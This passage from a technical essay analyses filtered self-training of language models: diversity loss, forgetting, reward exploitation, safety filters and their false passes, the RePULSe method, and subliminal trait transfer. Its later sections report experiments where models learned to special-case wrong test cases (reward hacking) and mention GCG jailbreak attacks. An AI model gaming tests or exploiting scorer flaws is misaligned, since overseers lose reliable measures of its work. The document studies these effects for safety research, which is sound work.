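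Many papers report pass@k instead. For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the pass rate, so it can't detect the loss of B. Its average over prompts falls only if the pass rate drops on some prompts. Suppose training raises one prompt's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.90 and lowers another's from 0.01 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.61.

Exact EM wouldn't lower the pass rate on any training prompt if the model could fit each one separately. A fall in pass@k therefore points to interference between prompts, or to poor generalisation when the prompts are new. Lost variety can contribute to poor generalisation, because a model that has dropped one solution method may fail on new problems where only that method works.

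### Entropy and pass@k in training runs

Xiong and colleagues tracked entropy for GRPO and for RAFT++, which trains on successes alone. On both the Qwen and Llama models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and KL divergence from the starting model rose faster early in training. RAFT++'s learning slowed later, once its entropy had settled at a low level.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on held-out test problems. Entropy dropped quickly when they trained on successes alone and stayed close to the base model's when they trained on failures alone. PPO and GRPO fell in between. The table gives pass@k percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

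| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Failures, plus successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on successes was already worse than the base model at k = 4. The AIME figures are weaker evidence, because the gap between 43.3 and 46.7 is a single problem.

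These results only seem to contradict the EM prediction, which assumes complete refits. The runs in both papers drew new samples after a few updates, so on average their successes-only training followed the path of policy gradient, which favours the more probable solution.

That explains why entropy fell, but not why it fell faster than under GRPO, which may be due to noise. On a prompt that the model always solves, updates from successes cancel on average, but in any one run the ratio of A to B follows a random walk. As B becomes rarer, so do the samples that could restore it. GRPO gives zero weight to a prompt whose samples all pass, so updates from that prompt no longer change the ratio. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the successes-only run had the highest share of such prompts.

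The clipping rule may also contribute to the loss of diversity. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, samples of a successful token with probability 0.01 stop affecting the update once its probability reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28 on the Llama model, entropy was steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training.

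Experiments closer to the EM procedure had more favourable results. ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, and filtering also raised pass@32 in Korman's Countdown experiments. Neither result shows whether the relative frequencies of different correct solutions stayed the same, since pass@k doesn't measure them.

Adding an entropy bonus to the objective is an unreliable remedy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy collapsed under GRPO, but directly maximising it made it grow uncontrollably and destabilised training. Even a stable bonus would pull the model towards uniform probabilities rather than its original proportions. Zhu and colleagues make a similar objection.

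### Whether training adds new solutions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. The base model could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training progressed. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. Training on a teacher's outputs, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning patterns.

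This is expected of any method that reweights a model's own samples, including filtering. But a language model gives every possible output some probability, so whether a solution counts as new depends on how many samples the researchers draw. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training on related problems raises that rate to 0.05, the model will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts and appear to have gained a new ability.

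Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that narrowing isn't inevitable, since a model trained on failures matched the base model on MATH at k = 256 and solved two more AIME problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position from the 2025 paper, as its title indicates. Ordering the training problems in a curriculum could plausibly help by raising pass rates on intermediate problems until the model starts to solve harder ones.

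### Does forward KL cover modes and reverse KL seek them?

A common argument is that fine-tuning should preserve diversity better than reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning is usually described as minimising forward KL and KL-penalised reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL to the Boltzmann target.

But the labels matter only when the model can't match the target, and the Boltzmann target preserves the ratio of A to B when the reward is binary. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the related result that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the KL-penalised optimum does too. It concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse.

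That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a positive probability can still be negligible. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0.95. B's share of their combined probability falls from 25% to 11% at β = 0.05, and to 0.2% at β = 0.01. With graded rewards, the target itself can be nearly collapsed, and minimising forward KL to that target would also lose B.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this effect, so it needs careful tuning. This is compatible with the earlier proof, which describes the optimum, not the path to it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the three-output example, A and B would each end up at 0.5. This prevents collapse but discards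 the starting model's preference for A, which exact filtering would keep. Adding a KL penalty restores part of that preference.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the covering and seeking labels in a simulation with bell curves. The target had one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. They measured how much overlap with the old peak the model had lost once its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

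When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL lost 0.64 and reverse KL lost 0.70, as expected from their labels. When the model started with two peaks, one already near the old knowledge, the result reversed. Forward KL lost 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely intact.

The second case may be a better analogy for language models, but it doesn't test divergence direction alone. The forward-KL runs drew their data only from the new peak, so their data included nothing to preserve the old one. The reverse-KL runs sampled from the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies the source of the samples as the key difference between the two objectives, with forward KL sampling from the target and reverse KL from the model. The learning rate also mattered, since forward KL failed to learn the new task when the rate was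 low. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new task was further away.

### Which forgetting experiments apply to filtering

Among all distributions whose outputs always pass the filter, the posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the model that generated the samples. By that measure, filtering changes the output distribution on the training prompts as little as possible. But EM gives no guarantee about other tasks, which training can also affect because they depend on the same parameters.

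Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that policy gradient with a binary reward is a form of EM and converges to the same minimum-KL solution. Their proof assumes a suitable family of models and either exact refits or refits whose errors have a finite sum. Small policy-gradient steps do not meet the condition on refits, even in the three-output example. The failure rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the sum of the errors grows without limit. The ratio of A to B also moves away from the minimum-KL value of 3 to 1. The theorem therefore applies better to filtering with complete refits than to ordinary policy gradient.

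In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared forgetting at similar performance on the new task. GRPO without a KL penalty left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

This comparison provides little evidence about filtered self-training, because the fine-tuned models were trained on solutions from other models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. Filtering those solutions for correctness doesn't make them likely under the student model.

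In a more relevant experiment on the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, drawing new samples as training progressed. The model forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from external models behaved more like ordinary fine-tuning. The source of the samples therefore mattered more than whether training used wrong answers.

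They also built a small experiment in which they could calculate the ideal training distribution. A network learned to classify images of clothing and digits, then trained further on the digits alone. An answer counted as correct if it named any digit with the right parity, so every digit image had several correct answers. The ideal labels followed the original network's distribution, restricted to correct answers and rescaled, which is what the E-step produces. Fine-tuning on these labels preserved more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. This is the clearest evidence that filtering doesn't inherently cause more forgetting, though a network choosing among ten labels avoids most of the sampling problems of a language model.

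### Old samples and fresh samples

Chen and colleagues ran a closer test on language models. They trained the same Llama and Qwen checkpoints by filtering and by GRPO, using the same correctness reward for both. For filtering, they drew five responses per prompt from the initial model, kept all the correct ones, and fine-tuned for two epochs. The target tasks were IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, which included MATH and two safety benchmarks.

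The table gives this loss in percentage points, with negative values for improvements. It also gives the KL divergence of the trained model from the initial one on the target task.

| Model and target task | Filtering once: loss | Filtering once: KL | GRPO: loss | GRPO: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 52.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
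| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 25.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Training on a model's own correct outputs does not by itself prevent forgetting. On MMLU, it caused slightly more forgetting than training on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the target task, even after ten epochs.

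Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch made a large difference. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the target-task accuracy of models trained on external answers, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. This version is still filtered self-training, and it is much closer to the full loop than a single round is.

Another of their comparisons is relevant to filtering, although they present it as a test of policy gradient. They ran REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no advantage estimate. The reward part of that update is the same as filtering with new samples at every step. It improved Qwen-2.5-7B's Countdown score by 11.9 points without harming performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on external answers improved the Countdown score by 10.4 points but lowered performance on other tasks by 29.2 points. GRPO improved the Countdown score by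 29.2 points, also without forgetting.

Fresh samples help even though one exact round of filtering already reaches the posterior, probably because repeated training on a fixed set makes the model fit the particular wording of those samples. Once the model matches the posterior, updates from fresh samples cancel on average, but updates from a fixed set keep moving it towards the same few texts.

The KL values support this explanation. If training only lowered the failure rate, and kept the proportions among correct outputs and among wrong outputs, the divergence could be at most log(1/failure rate), which is 13.8 for a model that fails once in a million attempts. If the reported values are totals per response, most of those for filtering are far too large to come from selection alone. GRPO's values on Countdown also exceed the limit, so GRPO changed more than correctness.

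Shenfeld and colleagues propose this KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in their digit experiment and 71% in their language-model experiments. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58% in the digit experiment. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their runs, which means a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. In the table, filtering Qwen on MMLU caused more forgetting than filtering it on IFEval, even though the KL was much smaller on MMLU.

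The divergence is therefore more useful as a warning than as a substitute for testing the model on other tasks. Both papers measure it in the direction that averages over the original model's outputs, so it becomes infinite if the trained model never produces a failure that the original sometimes produced. With A and B kept at 3 to 1, it rises from 1.1 at a pass rate of 95% to 3.5 at 99.9%. Someone comparing two methods at different accuracies could therefore mistake better performance for harmful drift.

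Neither paper tests whether restarting from the base model each round, as ReST-EM does, would reduce forgetting further. Singh and colleagues also didn't compare their BIG-Bench Hard results with those of policy gradient.

### Exploiting the reward

A filter with a fixed threshold limits how much an output can gain from an inflated score. Suppose a learned scorer gives 1 to good answers, 0 to bad ones, and 10 to a worthless output that exploits a flaw in the scorer. The starting model produces good answers with probability 0.40 and the exploit with probability 0.001. The table shows the exploit's probability after repeated exact rounds.

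| Selection rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scores above 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Weight by score | 2% | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| Keep the best of 8 | 0.8% | 6% | 40% | 98% |

The filter never removes the exploit, but it doesn't favour it over good answers. Weighting by score favours the exploit tenfold in every round. Best-of-8 selection ignores the size of the score, but it picks the exploit whenever one of the eight samples contains it, so the exploit's probability grows almost eightfold per round at first. The filter would also favour the exploit if the trainer kept raising the threshold, since a threshold above 1 would remove the good answers and leave only the exploit.

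Policy gradient on these scores also favours the exploit, because a model that always produces it earns the highest expected reward. A KL penalty limits this, but a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also limits the gain in good answers. With β = 1, the exploit has a probability of 93% at the optimum. With β = 5, this falls to 0.7%, but the probability of a good answer rises only from 40% to 45%. Converting scores to pass or fail before applying policy gradient caps extreme scores in the same way as filtering.

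Even then, false passes can affect the methods differently. Suppose A, the more common passing output in the three-output example, is wrong and only B is right. True accuracy starts at 10%. Exact filtering raises it to 25%, because B has a quarter of the posterior. Small policy-gradient steps favour the more common passing output, which increases A's probability relative to B's, so true accuracy is only 8% when the measured pass rate reaches 95%. If B were the false pass instead, this would help true accuracy.

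In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a learned reward too far lowered quality, measured by a separate reference reward, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The best-of-n experiments selected outputs without retraining the model, so they correspond to one round of selection and can't show how errors build up over repeated refits.

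More recently, Liao and colleagues report that repeatedly weighting images by reward concentrates an image generator on the highest-scoring ones and leads to collapse. Their method, SIFR, gives below-average images negative weights. It also penalises the model for moving away from a recent average of its own parameters, and increases the penalty when the change exceeds a set limit.

SIFR matched or outperformed two existing methods on all 12 combinations of model and reward. Its improvements also carried over to scoring models it hadn't trained on, which makes it less likely that SIFR was exploiting the flaws of a single scoring model. But scoring models can share flaws, so agreement between them doesn't prove quality. These experiments used graded rewards on images and provide only indirect evidence about pass-or-fail filtering of text.

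### Diagnosing side effects

Each check in the table compares the trained model with the one from before training, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

| Symptom | Likely cause in the loop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls across all outputs | Fewer failures, or lost variety | Entropy of passing outputs alone |
| Entropy falls among passing outputs | Small batches, low sampling temperature, or continued updates on solved prompts | Repeat a round with more samples at temperature 1 |
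| pass@1 rises but pass@256 falls | Lower pass rates on hard prompts | Pass rate for each prompt |
| Other abilities get worse | Repeated fitting to old samples | Resample each epoch and compare at equal target accuracy |
| Reward rises but independent scores fall | False passes, or graded selection of extreme scores | Review the highest-scoring outputs and a random sample of passes |

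## Using a safety filter: what conditioning removes and what it leaves

A safety filter, such as a classifier that flags harmful text, fits into the loop like any other pass-or-fail check. After an exact round, the new model is the old model conditioned on the output passing the filter. Failures can be much rarer than in mathematics, where a model may fail most of its attempts at a hard problem. The model may produce something harmful only once in fifty outputs, or once in a million.

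### What one round removes

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are bad, and the filter misses 10% of the bad ones and rejects no good ones. Of every 100,000 outputs, 98,000 are good and pass, 1,800 are bad and fail, and 200 are bad but pass (false passes). An exact round fits the model to the 98,200 outputs that passed, so bad outputs now make up 200/98,200, or 0.20%, of what it produces.

More generally, each round multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs by m/(1 − f), where m is the share of bad outputs that the filter misses and f is the share of good outputs that it rejects. If this filter also rejected 5% of good outputs, the bad share would be 0.21% instead of 0.20%. The harm depends on which good outputs it rejects. If the 5% includes every frank answer about drug doses, the model stops giving such answers.

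The effect of a second round depends on whether the filter repeats its mistakes. The table gives the share of bad outputs for three filters that all miss 10% of bad outputs in the first round. In the last column, the filter always misses the same 5% of the original bad outputs, and its other misses are random.

| Exact rounds | Same mistakes every time | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
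|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.020% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.002% | 0.10% |

A deterministic classifier belongs in the first column. After one round, the model no longer produces anything the classifier would reject, so the rate of harmful outputs measured by the classifier falls from 1.8% to zero, while the true rate is 0.20%. A human reviewer would have to read about 1,470 random outputs for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

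Independent mistakes look much better, but a filter that makes them can also reduce the weight of acceptable outputs. In one derivation, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) sets the probability that O = 1 to the probability that a text is inoffensive. A filter that accepts each output with that probability makes mistakes independently each time. But after five rounds, an acceptable output that it accepts 70% of the time keeps only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of its weight relative to one that it always accepts.

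The trainer could also leave the model unchanged and run the filter at deployment, discarding each unacceptable output and sampling again. Korbak and colleagues describe this as the simplest way to sample from a conditioned model. On the training prompts, it gives the same distribution as an exact round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still be worthwhile because it avoids the delay of resampling, keeps working if someone runs the model without the filter, and may carry over to new prompts. But if the trainer fine-tunes with a deterministic filter and then runs the same filter at deployment, the second pass catches only the unacceptable outputs that imperfect fine-tuning failed to remove.

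### What the filter leaves alone

Let T be any property of an output, such as flattering the user. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | pass) = P(T) · P(pass | T) / P(pass).

If flattering outputs pass as often as others, the fraction is 1 and flattery stays as common as it was, however many rounds follow. Even if flattery is strongly correlated with the filter's verdict, its share changes little when the filter rejects so few outputs. Suppose 30% of outputs are flattering, including every bad one. Removing 1.8% of all outputs then lowers the share of flattery only to 28.7%. An exact round can't change the probability of any property by more than the share of outputs that the filter rejects.

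Korbak and colleagues use the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Conditioning gives every string with a curse word zero probability and keeps all other strings in their original proportions. They present this as an advantage because it keeps the system from degenerating. It also means that a curse filter won't make the system more honest.

The event also has to be one the trainer can observe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a camera in a vault. We can condition a predictive model on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, since a thief could have put a picture in front of the lens. Likewise, a trainer who uses a safety filter conditions on the filter accepting an output, which ensures the output is harmless only as far as acceptance implies it.

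### Why rare failures are hard to train away

False passes are a fault in the definition of success. Rare failures are a problem even with a perfect filter. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may answer billions of queries, so a failure that occurs once in a million outputs still matters.

If a trainer draws 10,000 outputs from such a model, there is a 99% chance that none of them is bad. The filter then leaves the dataset unchanged. When the filter does reject an output, training makes that output less likely only indirectly, by making the kept ones more likely.

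Forward KL, the usual measure of fit, is a poor way to detect a failed refit here. In the 2% example, the starting model's forward KL from its posterior is log(1/0.982), or 0.018. A refit within 0.02 of its target would normally count as close, but the starting model meets that standard before any fine-tuning.

Policy gradient can lower the probability of a bad output directly, but only when the model samples it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Exact gradients would not solve the problem, because the expected update against a bad output is proportional to its probability. In a model with one good output, one bad output and a separate score for each, reducing the bad output's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about 4,500 steps at a step size of one. Reducing it from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million takes about 4.5 million. Fine-tuning on the good output alone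 takes almost the same number of steps. Real optimisers rescale gradients and networks generalise between similar outputs, so these figures illustrate the trend but don't predict training times.

One remedy is to choose prompts on which the model often fails. Zhao and colleagues note that in adversarial training, the trainer usually searches for prompts that elicit bad outputs, then samples the model's responses to them and filters those responses. This doesn't help with rare failures on ordinary prompts.

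### RePULSe: sampling the failures on purpose

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, keeps the prompt fixed and searches for bad outputs to it. It starts from a target distribution σ that favours low rewards. They consider two versions:

σ(y | x) ∝ p_θ(y | x) · exp(−κ · r(x, y))

σ(y | x) ∝ p_θ(y | x) if r(x, y) < η, and 0 otherwise.

The second target is the current model conditioned on failing, whereas the E-step conditions it on passing. In limited tests this target did worse than the exponential version, perhaps because it provides no signal when no samples fall below the threshold η. Both targets change with the current model, so training concentrates on the bad outputs that the model is still fairly likely to produce. Targets based on the original model did worse, again in limited tests.

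Sampling from σ requires a second language model, the proposal, which can start as a copy of the first. At each step, RePULSe draws several outputs from the proposal for each prompt and corrects for the proposal's mismatch with σ using importance weights, rescaled to sum to one. It also uses these samples to train the proposal.

Training the proposal minimises forward KL from σ, which encourages the proposal to cover all the outputs that σ makes likely. The proposal should find as many kinds of bad output as possible, because a kind that it misses gets no direct correction. By contrast, a model trained to give good answers may need to find only one good kind. A simpler forward-KL method worked about as well in a toy experiment but worse in larger ones. When all the proposal's samples for a prompt were the same, that method made the repeated output even more probable. The loss Zhao and colleagues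 chose has a second term that cancels the update in this case.

The main model then moves along

E[ (r − b) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ], y drawn from p_θ, minus α · E[ ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ], y drawn from σ.

The first part is ordinary REINFORCE, and the second lowers the probability of the bad outputs. Setting α to zero gives standard reinforcement learning.

To see how much the second part can add, suppose the bad output has reward −1 and every other output has reward +1, with κ = 5, α = 0.1 and exact sampling from σ. The pushes are on the bad output's score.

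| Probability of the bad output | Its share of σ | Push from REINFORCE | Push from the second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | −0.002 | −0.096 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | −0.000002 | −0.0022 |

At one in a million, the second part pushes about 1,100 times as hard. Its push also fades as the bad output disappears, because σ then approaches the model's own distribution, and lowering outputs in proportion to their own probabilities has no effect on average.

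Zhao and colleagues show that the second part has the same expected gradient as subtracting from the reward a penalty whose size depends on the prompt. RePULSe's contribution beyond a modified reward is therefore a better sampler. They included two baselines to isolate this contribution: REINFORCE with a simplified version of the penalty, and RePULSe with the main model as its own proposal.

### How well RePULSe worked

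In the toy experiment, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a hand-made list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could compute the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples. This probability fell quickly and then barely moved under PPO and REINFORCE, but it kept falling under RePULSe and ended much lower. Average reward was nearly identical for all methods.

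However, average reward did not reflect a loss of variety in the outputs. Without a KL penalty, typical outputs near the end of training included "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a strong KL penalty, outputs were varied ("college professor", "world leader"), and RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than penalised REINFORCE at a similar return (reward minus the KL penalty).

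The larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, and learned reward models.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of reward | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Strength of KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
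| Test samples per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe needs samples from both models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad outputs, though in the smaller setting the improvement appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. The advantage was larger when every method made the same number of updates. The best values of α were usually 0.1 to 0.2. Higher values lowered average return too much, and lower values did little to reduce bad outputs.

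They also attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens that elicits a harmful answer when added to a prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 samples fell below the reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts.

The half-budget comparison depends on training close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge, and the baselines with twice as many updates were far ahead. A model that rarely produces bad outputs to begin with may also give the proposal too little to learn from, and Zhao and colleagues expect exploration to be harder at larger scale. The proposal is a model trained to produce harmful text, so a capable one would be dangerous if it leaked.

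The experiments also can't measure the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the method, because each run has only 10,000 or 50,000 test samples. In the larger settings, the same reward model was used to guide training and to determine which outputs counted as bad. The results are therefore good evidence that RePULSe finds and suppresses rare outputs to which the reward model gives low scores, but they provide no evidence about harmful outputs that it scores highly, which are the equivalent of false passes.

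### Traits in data that looks clean

Exact conditioning doesn't change how often a trait appears if whether an output passes the filter is independent of that trait. In some experiments, fine-tuning on filtered data has made an unwanted trait stronger.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) named one such effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design and repeat it on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves, say, wolves. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything but such numbers and separators. A student starts from the same model without the system prompt and trains on the outputs that pass the filter. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

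No kept output mentions an animal, so the filter works by its own standard. But the system prompt still slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier work found that the effect depends on the few tokens where teacher and student would predict different digits, and that leaving these tokens out of the loss eliminates the effect. One proposed explanation is that raising the probability of certain numbers also raises that of unrelated words.

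Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 sequences with LoRA adapters. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its correction to a weight matrix can have. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves, which the untrained model did 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training, then in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
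| Qwen's default, then the same | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT", then the same | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT", then Qwen's default | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. Their evidence supports this well for the open models they tested, but the conclusion may not extend to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transfer and whose training method isn't public.

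Ordinary self-training lacks the main condition for passing on a hidden trait, which is a teacher that differs from the student. The same model, with the same prompt, generates the data and trains on it. When a model trains on its own unfiltered numbers, the updates cancel on average. A loop that restarts from the base model each round, as ReST-EM does, comes closest to meeting the condition. The latest model is then the teacher and the base model is the student, so a trait that appeared in an earlier round could in principle return through data that shows no sign of it.

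### Reward hacking from examples without hacks

The trait is closer to the training task in Azarbal and colleagues (2025), *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, and they counted any special-casing of it as a hack. During sampling, a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time.

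In one experiment, researchers drew ten outputs per problem, kept those without hacks, used a language model to screen out any remaining hacks, and then inspected the data by hand. This left 146 clean examples. They trained one model on these examples with the original system prompt and another without it. The model trained with the prompt hacked less than it had before training, but the one trained without it hacked significantly more than the untrained model on new problems from the same task.

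The reasoning in the kept outputs probably explains this. Half of it mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. By training on these outputs without the system prompt, the second model learned to think about passing tests even when not asked to.

This doesn't contradict the algebra of conditioning. The outputs were sampled from the model with the hack-encouraging prompt, not from the model without it, the same mismatch as in STaR's rationalisation. That mismatch explains the extra thinking about tests but not the hacks, since a model that perfectly fit data without hacks would never hack. The hacks must come from a partial refit, in which the model learned the reasoning more readily than the honest ending.

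An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model reasons about passing the tests in 5% of its outputs, and hacks in 40% of those and 1% of the rest, so its overall hack rate is about 3%. If training raises the share of outputs with such reasoning to 32% and halves both hack rates, the overall rate rises to 6.7%. If the share had instead started at 60% and fallen to 32%, with both hack rates again halved, the overall rate would have fallen from 24% to 6.7%.

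Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's clean examples, and in every model, removing the system prompt for training led to more hacking than keeping it. Without it, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with. Since the effect appeared in other base models, it can't be purely subliminal.

One reader of the post suspected that the screening had missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that she had read many of the examples and removed two or three hacks it had missed, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested that filtering had mostly removed the problems that invite hacking, leaving those where the model talks about hacking without doing it. Taking the best of ten outputs reduces this bias, because even a problem with frequent hacks usually yields a clean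 output. A third pointed out that the post's comparison with training on hacks under the hack-encouraging prompt isn't like for like. Several asked for a run on the final programs without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of the explanation. Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable.

The model that kept its prompt resembles filtered self-training, and its filter worked as EM predicts. The other model resembles loops that sample with a hint or special instructions and remove them before fine-tuning. Azarbal and colleagues don't believe this mechanism explains reward hacking in today's leading models. Azarbal's later method, recontextualization, changes the prompt in the opposite direction. The model samples under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains under one that tolerates it.

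### Is conditioning gentler than maximising?

Some researchers see conditioning as a safer goal than reward maximisation. Korbak, for example, argues that nobody can be certain of having specified the right reward, and that a capable system may find unexpected ways to score well. Human-written text carries a great deal of information about what people want, so staying close to it could keep a model's behaviour understandable and rule out actions that no human would consider.

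Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities from language models. They count fine-tuning as one way to condition. Their argument assumes that the model is a predictor of the world. They also warn of potentially fatal problems, especially when the model predicts what a malign AI system would write.

We can measure how gentle a pass-or-fail filter is by the most it can raise any output's probability. An exact round multiplies the probability of every passing output by one over the pass rate, so with the safety filter above, no output becomes more than 1.8% more likely. A model that maximises a graded score has no such limit, and may end up producing only an output that was once extremely rare.

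Repeating the training with the same filter doesn't remove the limit, because exact rounds after the first change nothing. If the trainer adds a new filter in each round, the result is the original model conditioned on passing all of them, and the limit is one over the share of the original model's outputs that pass them all. Ten filters that each accept 98% of what reaches them allow a gain of at most 22%, while ten that each accept 10% allow a factor of up to ten billion, which is hard to distinguish from maximisation. The limit therefore depends on the total share of outputs rejected, which a trainer can measure by running every filter on saved outputs from the original model.

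False passes matter more as this factor, one over the pass rate, grows. Suppose that on a difficult task, 0.1% of outputs succeed and 0.2% fail but still pass the check. One exact round multiplies both shares by 333, so two-thirds of the new model's outputs are false passes, even though the new model is as close to the original as any model that always passes can be. The argument from closeness is therefore strong for a safety filter that rejects a few outputs in a hundred, and weak for a verifier on problems that the model almost never solves.

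When the reward is only pass or fail, a model conditioned on passing has the highest possible expected reward, just as a reward-maximising model does, so the two differ less than they first appear to.

All of this describes the exact posterior. Korbak separates the claim that training with a KL penalty amounts to conditioning in the limit from the stronger claim that the models people train behave like conditioned ones. The coding experiment is a reason not to assume the second claim, at least when the prompt changes between sampling and training. A trainer can test the second claim by filtering fresh outputs from the original model and comparing them with unfiltered outputs from the trained model on the same prompts. If training has only conditioned the model, the two sets should match, within sampling error, in every measured property, including those the filter does not check.
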